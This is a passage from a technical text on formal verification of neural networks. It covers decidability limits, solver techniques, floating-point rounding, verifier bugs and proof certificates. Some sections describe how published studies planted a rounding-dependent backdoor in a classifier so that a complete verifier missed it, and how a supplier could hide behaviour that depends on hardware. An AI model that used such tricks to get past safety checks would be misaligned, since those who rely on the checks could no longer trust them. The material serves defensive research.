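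Finite arithmetic is decidable because an algorithm can try every input. This holds for any deployed model with a fixed number of features, because computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. However, two 32-bit features have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion per second. The worst cases may also be harder than for ideal real numbers. Verifying quantised networks against bit-vector requirements is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally expect PSPACE-hard problems to be harder than NP-complete ones.

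The theory also remains decidable when unknown real numbers are multiplied together, as the logician Alfred Tarski showed, but the best known general algorithms take doubly exponential time. This means the exponent grows exponentially. When n is 10, 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. Checking only whether a solution exists is somewhat easier but still hard. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) gives the example of fitting eleven squares with sides of length 1 into a larger square. A formula of modest size can express whether they fit into a square of a given size, yet in 2021 mathematicians knew only that the smallest such square has sides between 3.788 and 3.878. If solvers could handle such formulas efficiently, mathematicians could have used them to find the side length to any accuracy.

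Abrahamsen and colleagues prove that training a network exactly is as hard as deciding whether any set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even when the network has a single hidden layer and no ReLUs. An attacker who can change the weights freely and wants a particular output for each input on a list faces the same problem. The query multiplies unknown weights together, and its solutions may need irrational numbers or an enormous number of digits, so a solver can't simply try candidate values as it can for Boolean variables.

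### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

In the 1950s Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when the exponential function is added. The question was still open in April 2026, according to Bollig's lecture notes. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity*, a theoretical physics work from September 2026 that draws on this part of logic, also treats decidability as a conjecture.

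In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) considered neural networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid σ, tanh (a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1) and the less common NLReLU, which is ln(1 + max(0, a)). They proved that a single algorithm can decide every verification query for these networks if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

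One direction is easy because each of these functions can be written with exponentials, as in the earlier formula for the sigmoid. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also decide the queries.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues had to build multiplication and exponentials out of the networks' own functions. They used the fact that a query can run a function backwards. If a query contains the condition x = σ(a) and fixes x, the solver has to find the a that produces it. For any x between 0 and 1, this gives three values:

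- x = σ(a) makes a equal to ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
- x = tanh(b) makes 2b equal to ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- c = NLReLU(x) makes c equal to ln(1 + x)

In the sum a − 2b + c, everything cancels except ln(x). For x = 0.5, the sum is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln(0.5). When x is 1 or more, NLReLU(x − 1) gives ln(x) directly.

The other operations can be defined using the logarithm. The exponential function is its inverse. To multiply two positive numbers p and q, the query includes the constraint ln(r) = ln(p) + ln(q), which makes r their product. Negative numbers only need their signs handled separately.

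A gap remains because Tarski's question covers formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists", while a verification query uses only "there exists". Isac and colleagues closed it with a theorem by the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie about the function e to the power 1/(1 + x²). An algorithm can rewrite any formula with this function to use only "there exists", and deciding the rewritten formulas is enough to answer Tarski's question.

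The proof needs NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues left removing this requirement to future work. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's question would still provide an algorithm, but a negative one would not show that verification is undecidable. Earlier work had shown that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. For deeper ones, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct answer.

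Most logicians who work on the problem start from another result of Macintyre and Wilkie, who proved in the 1990s that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond those that follow from rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. It matters because an algorithm sometimes must determine whether two complicated expressions are exactly equal. Computing their digits can't prove that they are equal, because expressions that agree to a million digits might differ in the next one. The conjecture limits the ways in which they can be equal.

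No solver can decide all formulas with sine, because such formulas can define the whole numbers. The conditions 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 and sin(p) = 0 force p to be π, and adding sin(n · p) = 0 forces n to be a whole number. A solver that could decide all these formulas could therefore decide all equations in whole numbers, including the sums of cubes above, and no algorithm can do that. The argument needs angles of unlimited size. If every angle stays within one full turn, as the joints of a robot arm might, these conditions allow only a few whole numbers, and decidability again follows from a version of Schanuel's conjecture.

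### Inputs of any length

Every query so far had a fixed number of features. Some models accept inputs of any size, such as a text or a network of linked accounts, and verifying them can be undecidable even if they use no function more complicated than ReLU.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state. Bollig shows that no algorithm can always determine whether such a network accepts at least one sequence, even if the network has ReLUs inside and a single sigmoid at the end.

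Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked the same question about transformer encoders, which classify a text after letting each position gather information from the others. The question is undecidable for encoders with these properties:

- the text can have any length
- each position i comes with the number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i
- a small ReLU network scores how relevant one position is to another
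- each position takes information only from the positions with the highest score

No algorithm can decide for every encoder whether it accepts any text at all. The proof uses a puzzle in which rules fix which kinds of tile may lie next to each other. For each puzzle, it constructs an encoder that accepts a text only if the text describes a correct tiling. An algorithm that could decide the question for every encoder could therefore solve every such puzzle, which is known to be impossible. The result holds even if the encoder computes with limited precision, as long as the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

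Ordinary transformers do not have the last property in the list, because they use softmax to mix information from all positions. They also store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the question is decidable for encoders with fixed-width numbers, whatever the length of the text. Deciding it can still take an enormous amount of computation, because the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in general. A solution may be exponentially longer than the description of the model, and could be too long to write down.

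Limiting the length of the text also makes the question decidable for any encoder whose output a computer can calculate. Trying every text is impractical, though, because 100 possible characters in 500 positions give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts. The problem is NP-complete if a limit of n adds n symbols to the size of the query, and NEXPTIME-complete if the analyst writes the limit as an ordinary number, so that 1,000,000 adds only seven.

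Limiting a proof to inputs up to a certain length need not weaken it if the system enforces the same limit. A mail filter, for example, can reject longer messages before they reach the model, so the proof covers every message the model receives.

Graph neural networks take in nodes and the links between them. Each layer combines each node's numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, found that whether verification is decidable depends on whether the network classifies a whole graph or a single node.

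When a graph network takes whole graphs of unlimited size as input, no algorithm can always tell whether some graph produces a given output, provided that nodes can have enough neighbours and carry sufficiently detailed labels. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is to decide whether dominoes from a given set, each with one word on top and another below, can be placed in a row so that the top and bottom read the same. For example, placing a/ab before ba/a gives "aba" on both top and bottom. Each domino may appear any number of times, so an unsuccessful search has no length at which it can stop. Sälzer and Lange turn each set of dominoes into a graph network that outputs 0 exactly when its input describes such a row.

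For single nodes, the question is decidable if the number of neighbours per node is limited. After two layers, a node's result depends only on nodes at most two links away. If every node has at most three neighbours, the result depends on at most 1 + 3 + 3 · 2 = 10 nodes, however large the whole graph is. These nodes can be linked in only finitely many ways, and each way gives an ordinary query in linear real arithmetic.

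Sälzer and Lange note that published work on attacks against graph networks limits how many links or nodes the attacker can change. The number of possible graphs is then finite, so the impossibility result does not apply. It would apply to an attempt to prove that a malware classifier never accepts a harmful program, whatever the program's size.

Even in the undecidable cases, a solver could find every attack that exists. It could try all texts of length 1, then all of length 2, and so on, until it reached a text that fools the model. But when there is no such text, no algorithm can always prove it. Undecidability here affects only unsat, the answer that a defender usually wants. The results also don't rule out incomplete methods, which can prove some transformers safe and return unknown for others.

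### Borderline queries

Smooth functions cause a different difficulty. If the attacker's options lie within fixed limits, a solver can settle every query about a sigmoid network except those in which the attacker only just succeeds or only just fails.

Take a single sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), with x between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is exactly 0.5 and the function increases, σ(x) is never below 0.5. Suppose a solver tries to prove this by *interval refinement*: it computes a lower bound for σ on an interval and, if the bound is too weak, cuts the interval in half and tries again. On the interval from 0 to w, the numerator is at least 1 and the denominator is at most 1 + eʷ, which gives

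σ(x) ≥ 1 / (1 + eʷ).

For w = 1 the bound is 0.269. For w = 0.001 it rises to 0.49975, but it stays below 0.5 for every w greater than 0. After enough halving, the solver can rule out any interval that starts above zero, but the interval that touches zero always remains, so the solver never returns an answer.

Changing the threshold slightly in either direction removes the problem. For the query σ(x) < 0.499, the solver rules out all the intervals once it has halved them to a width of 1/256, and returns unsat. For σ(x) < 0.501, x = 0 is a counterexample.

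The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Suppose the attacker succeeds if the score falls below a threshold. If the lowest score the attacker can reach is above the threshold, sufficiently fine intervals will prove the attack impossible. If it is below the threshold, then because a small change in the input changes the score only a little, a whole neighbourhood of inputs succeeds, and a fine enough search will hit one of them. The refinement can go on forever only when the lowest score equals the threshold.

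The limits on the input are essential because, if x can be any real number, σ(x) gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The query σ(x) ≥ 1 is then borderline, even though no individual value of x is a borderline case.

A solver would settle the example at once if it used the fact that σ is increasing, but such shortcuts are rarely available for a network with hundreds of sigmoids. Linear arithmetic does not have this problem because the solver can calculate with exact fractions, which is how it could find the small detector's borderline attack at ε = 0.2.

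Queries exactly on the border between safe and unsafe are unlikely to come up by chance. But an analyst searching for the largest safe ε moves closer to that border with each query, and can expect each one to take longer than the last.

### Loosening the query by δ

If only borderline queries cause trouble, a solver can avoid running forever by allowing a small error. The solver dReal works this way. The analyst chooses a small positive number δ, and dReal returns one of two answers:

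- **unsat:** the original query has no solution
- **δ-sat:** the query has a solution once its constraints are loosened by δ

Loosening a constraint t ≥ 0 by δ gives t ≥ −δ. An equation such as y = σ(z) then requires only that y and σ(z) differ by at most δ. When all variables have fixed limits, this method always stops, even for formulas with exponentials and sine.

In the example, σ(x) < 0.5 has no solution, but δ = 0.001 loosens the condition to σ(x) < 0.501. The solver can then stop at x = 0 and return δ-sat, which is a false alarm.

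Loosening the constraints cannot make the solver miss an attack, because any real attack satisfies the original constraints and therefore also the looser ones, so the solver must not return unsat. If only the loosened query has a solution, the solver may return either answer. An unsat answer is therefore as strong as an ordinary proof that there is no attack, but a δ-sat answer leaves open whether there is one.

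The meaning of the answers is reversed in the privacy queries, where unsat means that the attacker has learned something. Suppose the solver looks for a second value of a patient's gene that fits a known dose, and returns δ-sat. The second value may fit only the loosened constraints. If so, the patient's gene has leaked, and treating δ-sat as sat would miss the leak.

Small errors can also grow as they pass through a network. If a hidden unit's output may be wrong by 0.001 and the next layer multiplies it by 200, the score may be wrong by 0.2. An analyst should therefore run the input from a δ-sat answer through the real model. The attack is real if the model fails on that input. Otherwise, the analyst can repeat the query with a smaller δ, which takes longer but rules out more false alarms.

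Isac and colleagues describe a form of loosening that affects only the output. They show how to add a few units to a network so that a requirement made up of several linear conditions becomes a single condition on one new output. For the two conditions p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, the new output is

−max(0, −p) − max(0, −q).

It is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise, so the question is whether it can reach 0. For a deep sigmoid network, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always answer this exactly. But earlier work had shown that if the answer may be off by a small given amount, the problem is decidable and NP-complete, the same as for ReLU networks.

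### Replacing curves with straight lines

A solver can also keep the query exact and approximate the functions, improving the approximation only where it affects the answer. MathSAT and cvc5 use this technique, called *incremental linearization*, for products and exponentials.

Suppose a query contains the condition

eᶻ ≤ 1.5 · z + 0.8, with z between 0 and 1.

The solver replaces eᶻ with a new variable E and starts with a simple fact about the exponential function, E ≥ 1 + z. Everything is now linear, and it proceeds as follows:

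1. The linear query is satisfiable, for example with z = 1 and E = 2. But e¹ is about 2.718, so this solution is wrong. The exponential curve lies above each of its tangents, and the tangent at z = 1 gives a new fact, E ≥ 2.718 · z.
2. The solver tries again and finds z = 0.5 and E = 1.5. The true value of e⁰·⁵ is about 1.649. The tangent at z = 0.5 gives E ≥ 1.648 · z + 0.824, with the numbers rounded down so that the statement remains true.
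3. To satisfy the original condition as well, 1.648 · z + 0.824 would have to be at most 1.5 · z + 0.8. This requires a negative z, which the query does not allow. The answer is unsat.

The unsat answer is exact, because every line the solver added follows from the real exponential function. Three lines were enough, although no finite number of lines describes the whole curve. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 tool for the robot arm worked similarly, using finer intervals after each false alarm.

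Sat answers are harder to obtain. The values of eᶻ are almost never fractions, so a solution of the linear query rarely matches the exponential function exactly. The solver has to prove separately that a true solution lies nearby, and it returns unknown if it cannot. For a security query, the analyst can often avoid this proof by taking only the input from the proposed solution and running the model on it to compute all the other values. If the model's output has the wrong label by a clear margin, the attack is real.

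Borderline queries are a problem for this method too, because the solver can keep adding tangents that exclude individual wrong solutions without ever excluding all of them.

### Four reasons for an open result

A query can stay open for several reasons, and the analyst needs to know which one applies before choosing what to do about it.

If the solver reached its time limit, more time may be enough. If it ran out of memory, running it longer on the same machine will not help, but splitting the query into smaller ones may. Either failure can occur even when the theory is decidable.

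A solver can also return `unknown` after a few seconds, well before it runs out of time or memory. This means it has tried all its methods for this kind of formula, and running it again with the same settings will usually give the same result. In SMT-LIB, the command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` returns the reason. The standard replies include `memout`, when the solver ran out of memory, and `incomplete`, when its methods could not decide the formula.

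Finally, the solver may not support an *operation* in the formula, such as the exponential function. Normally it reports an error. Some analysts avoid this by declaring `exp` as an uninterpreted function, which lets the solver assign it any values. An unsat answer is then still valid, because if no function makes the query true, the exponential function does not either. But a sat answer may not hold for the real exponential function, since the solver might have set `exp` of 1 to −5.

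### What to try next

Some remedies only make the problem easier to solve, while others change what the solver's answer means. It makes sense to start with the first kind.

The least intrusive remedy is to *tighten the bounds* on the values inside the model. Correct bounds may eliminate many case splits, and they remove no solutions, so "sat" and "unsat" mean the same as before.

The analyst can also *split the input region* and solve each part separately. Take the small detector with ε = 0.18, so that x1 is at least 0.72 and x2 lies between 0.42 and 0.78. Using only the lowest and highest value of each unit, the lower bound on the score was 0.28, too weak to exclude a score of 0.5. With the range of x2 in four parts, the same crude method works:

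| Range of x2 | Lowest h1 | Lowest h2 | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.465 | 0.14 | 0.255 | 0.535 |
| 0.465 to 0.51 | 0.185 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.51 to 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 to 0.78 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.64 |

Every part is unsat, so the whole query is unsat. A sat answer for any part would have been an attack on the whole. If the solver had failed to decide one part, the other three proofs would still hold, and any attack would have to lie in the undecided part, so the analyst could concentrate attack tests there. However, the number of parts grows very quickly with the number of features.

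If the solver still cannot decide the query, the analyst can *over-approximate* the model, replacing it with one that allows more behaviour, for example by putting straight-line bounds on each sigmoid. An unsat answer also holds for the real model, but a sat answer may be a false alarm. The same is true of *loosening the constraints by δ*, which also guarantees that the solver eventually stops if the inputs are bounded. In privacy queries, either method can hide a leak.

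*Changing the solver* does not change the meaning of the query if the new solver accepts the same formula, and it can make a large difference, as in the tests by Katz and colleagues. An analyst with several solvers may want to try this first. But moving to a solver for another theory can change what is being proved. For example, encoding a sigmoid network in bit-vectors makes the query decidable, but the proof applies only to the quantised network.

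The last resort is to *weaken the property* by giving the attacker a smaller ε, shorter texts or fewer features to change. Sat answers then carry over to the original property but unsat answers do not, which is the opposite of over-approximation. An attack that works with a smaller ε also works with the original one, but a proof for ε = 0.15 does not rule out an attack by someone who can change each feature by 0.18.

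A very small change to a borderline query may be enough for the solver to decide it. An analyst who cannot prove that a score stays at or above 0.5 may be able to prove that it stays above 0.499. If the operator then lowers the detector's threshold to 0.499, the weaker property is sufficient, though the detector will flag a few more harmless files.

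## When an answer is wrong

A wrong unsat is worse than an unknown because it makes a vulnerable model look secure, while after an unknown the analyst knows that the question is still open. Falaschi and colleagues' claim that the approach is correct holds only if the formula matches the program that actually runs and the solver works correctly. Either condition can fail, because most formulas describe exact real numbers while deployed models round their results, and solvers are complicated programs with bugs.

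### Rounding in the small detector

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. Double precision is accurate to about 16 decimal digits, and single precision, the default in the main machine learning libraries, to about seven. Neither format can store 0.7 exactly, and most calculations add more rounding error.

With ε = 0.2, the solver found that the file (0.7, 0.4) evades the small detector with a score of exactly 0.5. In double precision, the detector computes:

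- h1 = 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.10000000000000009
- h2 = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.29999999999999993
- y = 2 · h1 + h2 = 0.5000000000000001

The score is now above 0.5, so the running detector flags the file and the attack fails. The analyst would discover this by running the detector on the file.

Rounding can also hide a real attack. The file (0.7, 0.4000000000000002) has an exact score of 0.5000000000000002. If an analyst asks whether this one file escapes detection, the correct answer for the formula is unsat. But the running detector computes a score of 0.49999999999999994 and misses the file.

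The result also depends on the order of the additions. If the programmer computes h1 as (0.7 − 1) + 0.4, the file (0.7, 0.4) scores 0.4999999999999999 and evades the detector. Software libraries use the order that runs fastest on each processor, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

In the small detector, these errors affect only files whose scores are almost exactly 0.5. Larger networks accumulate more error, and an attacker can search for borderline inputs or supply a network that makes the errors much larger.

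### False proofs of safety

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for borderline inputs to two ordinary image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for objects in small colour photographs. For each network, they took 32 images verified as safe by MIPVerify, which turns each query into an integer programming problem. They darkened each image until it only just passed verification, then searched within the perturbation bound for an image that the network, when run, would label differently.

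They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an attack that MIPVerify had ruled out. They found such attacks in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm that was the least accurate of the five methods, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four.

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear relaxations. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images safe but none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds kept it from approving images so close to the border. This protection disappeared when they designed the network themselves, and CROWN approved a network that failed under all five implementations.

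In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside the verifier MIPVerify. They added a backdoor that made a digit classifier change its answer to the next digit if the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That pixel was black in every test image, so an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.1 could always trigger the backdoor. This made 100% of the test images vulnerable, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

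The backdoor depended on an order of addition that the verifier did not reproduce. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the first addition rounds away the 2020, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. Zombori and colleagues also built a small test network that misled MIPVerify whichever of three solvers it used, two commercial and one open source.

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still produce false proofs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code has been formally proved correct. It calculates how quickly the network's scores can change as the input changes. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found no false certificates for any test image at the usual perturbation bounds. Murray did find false certificates for specially chosen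 images, but only for changes of about two millionths or less.

Murray then altered the weights of the three networks to increase their rounding errors, by a factor of about a million in the digit classifier. In exact arithmetic the digit classifier behaved almost as before, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found attacks on 24 of them. Attacks also succeeded against 204 and 370 approved images on the other two networks, and the search could have missed others on all three.

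Rounding is a small risk when an organisation trains its own network and checks ordinary inputs. It matters much more when the network comes from a supplier who wants it to pass verification. That supplier could make the hidden behaviour depend on the hardware or software that runs the network, so that tests on one machine would not reveal it.

### Leaving room for rounding

An analyst can guard against rounding error by proving slightly more than necessary, for instance by verifying ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, but only if the analyst can also prove that the rounding error is smaller than this margin. Jia and Rinard warn that guessing the size of the margin provides no guarantee.

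This is easy for the small detector, because scoring a file takes only a few operations on small numbers, and their combined error in double precision is below 10⁻¹⁵. If every exact score in the region is at least 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁵, the running detector will flag every file there. With ε = 0.18, the lowest exact score is 0.58, so the proof holds for the running detector as well as the formula.

Murray extends the idea to larger networks. The method calculates the largest rounding error that each layer can add and how much the later layers can magnify it. It also checks that no number becomes too large to store. The certifier then approves an input only if

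m − L · ε − E > 0,

where m is the computed lead of the winning label over a rival, L is the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the input, and E is the total allowance for rounding. The allowance has two parts, because rounding can affect both the original input and the attacker's version. The small detector has L = 4, since changing both features by ε changes the score by at most 4ε. For the file (0.9, 0.6), m is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. With ε = 0.18, that leaves 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08 to cover E.

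The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, but it also rejected some inputs that the exact-arithmetic check had approved. To recover some of these, Murray also ran each network in double precision, measured how far its results differed from those in single precision, and used this measurement in place of part of the worst-case estimate. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each version approved.

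| Test set | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

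The loss on the colour photographs was large because they have many more input values, which makes the possible rounding error large compared with the small change allowed to the attacker. In 16-bit arithmetic, the allowance for rounding error became so large that the method approved nothing. The size of the network was not the cause, since the 62-class character network had the same architecture and lost little.

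A verifier that tracks a range for each unit can use *outward rounding*, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If it keeps three decimal places, it stores a lower bound of 0.57836 as 0.578 and an upper bound of 0.57836 as 0.579. Rounding then widens the range but never excludes a possible value. To cover the running network, the verifier must also widen each range by the network's own possible error. That error depends on the implementation, so switching to Winograd convolution or a less precise chip could invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

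Another option is to design the network so that rounding errors cannot build up. For example, if every weight and every signal is a multiple of 1/16, every weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the hardware's error is less than 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 always gives the exact sum. Different processors and the verifier then get the same result.

To defend against their own backdoor with less computation, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. Changes of about one part in a billion did not affect the accuracy of the digit classifier, and in about half the cases they permanently disabled the backdoor. When the backdoor survived, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. The authority that approves the network should therefore approve the altered version, which is safe to use if the change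 has disabled the backdoor. This defence targets a particular attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

Rounding also affects *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a company prove that its model has some property without revealing the model. These proofs approximate fractions using whole-number arithmetic, which loses more precision than floating point. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier protocols for certifying neural networks did not account for the resulting errors. Its own system computes ranges that allow for them. The system was also up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier protocol at proving individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people alike.

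### Verifying the code

The most direct solution is to write the query in floating-point arithmetic, so that the formula describes every rounding step. The theory of floating-point arithmetic is decidable, and existing tools for checking ordinary software support it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well these tools handle neural networks.

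Researchers wrote 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks, each with a property to check. They knew the right answer for most of them in advance, either because they had built the program to have it or because they had tried every possible input. One program computes the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as x rises from 15 to 15.00000286.

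Manino and colleagues gave eight tools 15 minutes for each program. On average, a tool gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 faults that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. The benchmark included 331 properties of networks with 64 to 512 neurons from VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition for neural network verifiers. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven tools solved none.

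To prove something about the running program, an analyst must therefore use either floating-point queries, which work only for very small networks, or real-number queries with a proven allowance for rounding. The second option seems better for most networks, since Murray's method takes only a few milliseconds per input.

### Bugs in verifiers

Some of the wrong answers in Manino and colleagues' tests had causes other than the difficulty of floating-point arithmetic. ESBMC, one of the eight tools, made no mistakes in the main comparison, but its 2023 version had given 295 wrong answers on the same programs. The developers investigated and found an error in a general-purpose proof method, unrelated to neural networks, that had gone unnoticed until an earlier version of the benchmark exposed it. The 2025 release solved more programs than the 2024 one but introduced ten new wrong answers, and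 the 2026 release had none. Manino and colleagues all help to develop ESBMC.

General-purpose SMT solvers have bugs too. To find them, researchers generate formulas whose answers they already know. For example, x > 3 has the solution x = 4, and y < 5 has the solution y = 2. A test program can introduce z = x + y and replace x with z − y, which gives

z − y > 3 and y < 5.

The values z = 6 and y = 2 must solve this problem, even though it looks new, so a solver that returns unsat has a bug. Repeating such steps produces large formulas that exercise unusual parts of the solver. Such testing has exposed wrong answers in both Z3 and cvc5.

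Researchers long relied on comparing neural network verifiers with one another to catch wrong answers. This fails when only one tool reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of queries about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no other participant had found a counterexample. The organisers later discovered that the proofs were invalid because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

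Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain hidden attacks. For each chosen input, they picked a random change within the perturbation bound and trained the network to mislabel the changed input. They also trained the network to resist ordinary attack algorithms, because many verifiers try these first and would otherwise return sat without running the code that produces proofs. After training, they discarded every hidden attack that a stronger attack algorithm could find.

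The finished benchmark had 26 networks with 206 hidden attacks. It also included ordinary queries so that developers could not assume every answer was sat. It revealed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A verifier that times out on these queries passes the test, so a pass may only mean that the verifier ran out of time before it could give a wrong answer.

The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench. In 2025 every query in it was satisfiable, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that any unsat answer probably means a bug.

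Another set of queries, SAT ReLU, tests for both false solutions and missed ones. It consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, written as ReLU networks much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. A second output restricts the inputs to 0 and 1, so a verifier that handles this output incorrectly may report a solution that doesn't correspond to any truth assignment for the original formula.

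### When a counterexample counts

VNN-COMP requires a tool that answers sat to provide a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the model on it. If two tools disagree, the sat answer is accepted if its counterexample is valid. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. But if a tool wrongly answers unsat and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers usually cannot detect the mistake.

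Competition rules need to define precisely what counts as a valid counterexample. To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the query's constraints. For the small detector with ε = 0.1999, the lowest exact score in the region is 0.5004, so the correct answer is unsat. If the rules let each feature fall outside its range by 0.0001, a tool could submit (0.7, 0.4), which scores exactly 0.5. The organisers would then have to accept both sat and unsat as correct.

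*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the input must satisfy the original constraints exactly, so (0.7, 0.4) would not count. The organisers run every submitted input through the same version of the same software and check the output. If the output also meets the constraints exactly, the attack is valid and any tool that answered unsat was wrong.

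If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot refute another tool's proof. With ε = 0.19998, for example, the lowest score in the detector's region is 0.50008. A tool that submitted the input with this score as an attack would keep its points, as would a tool that correctly answered unsat. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome of very close cases still depends on the chosen software.

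Counterexamples can also fail when the network runs in a different program. Manino and colleagues translated 208 competition queries with known attacks into C and replayed the attacks. For two of the queries, none of the attacks worked in the C version.

### A proof that anyone can check

An unsat answer gives no input to run through the model, but the solver can supply a proof to check instead. For linear constraints, the proof is a short list of numbers.

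Take the small detector with ε = 0.18, and suppose that both ReLUs are on. The attacker's limits are x1 ≥ 0.72 and x2 ≥ 0.42. The score is 3·x1 + x2 − 2, so an attack needs 3·x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5. Multiplying the limit on x1 by 3 and adding the limit on x2 gives

3·x1 + x2 ≥ 3 · 0.72 + 0.42 = 2.58.

No file can meet both conditions. The *certificate* consists of the multipliers, which are 3 for the limit on x1 and 1 each for the limit on x2 and the attack condition. A solver may need a long search to find them, but checking them takes a few multiplications and additions. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like these has no solution.

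The complete proof also has to cover the cases where a ReLU is off:

| Case | The attack needs | The other limits give | How to get this bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.14 | add x1 ≥ 0.72 and x2 ≥ 0.42 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 3·x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5 | 3·x1 + x2 ≥ 2.58 | add 3 times x1 ≥ 0.72 and x2 ≥ 0.42 |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.44 | add 2 times x1 ≥ 0.72 and x2 − x1 ≥ 0 |

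A checking program confirms that the arithmetic in each row is correct and that the rows cover every case. If the solver had omitted the last row, the checker would reject the proof, even though the other two rows are correct.

The checker should calculate with exact fractions, but the solver may use fast, rounded arithmetic to find the multipliers. Suppose the solver returns 2.999 instead of 3. The limits then give 2.999·x1 + x2 ≥ 2.57928. Since x1 cannot be negative, 3·x1 + x2 is also at least 2.57928, and the contradiction remains. If rounding had made the multipliers too inaccurate to prove a contradiction, the checker would reject them and the query would remain unresolved.

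*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses such certificates so the analyst does not have to trust the solver. It also covers intermediate steps, such as a claim that some ReLU is always on. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check a certificate grows in proportion to the size of the constraints and of the fractions involved.

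A large query may have many cases, and each needs its own certificate. Each case split adds one case, so a full proof of the property that took Katz and colleagues about 1.5 million splits would need about 1.5 million certificates. With 500 multipliers in each, the proof would contain about 750 million numbers. Clause learning and better bounds reduce the number of cases, but the solver must then prove that those steps are valid too.

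### Verified checkers and verified verifiers

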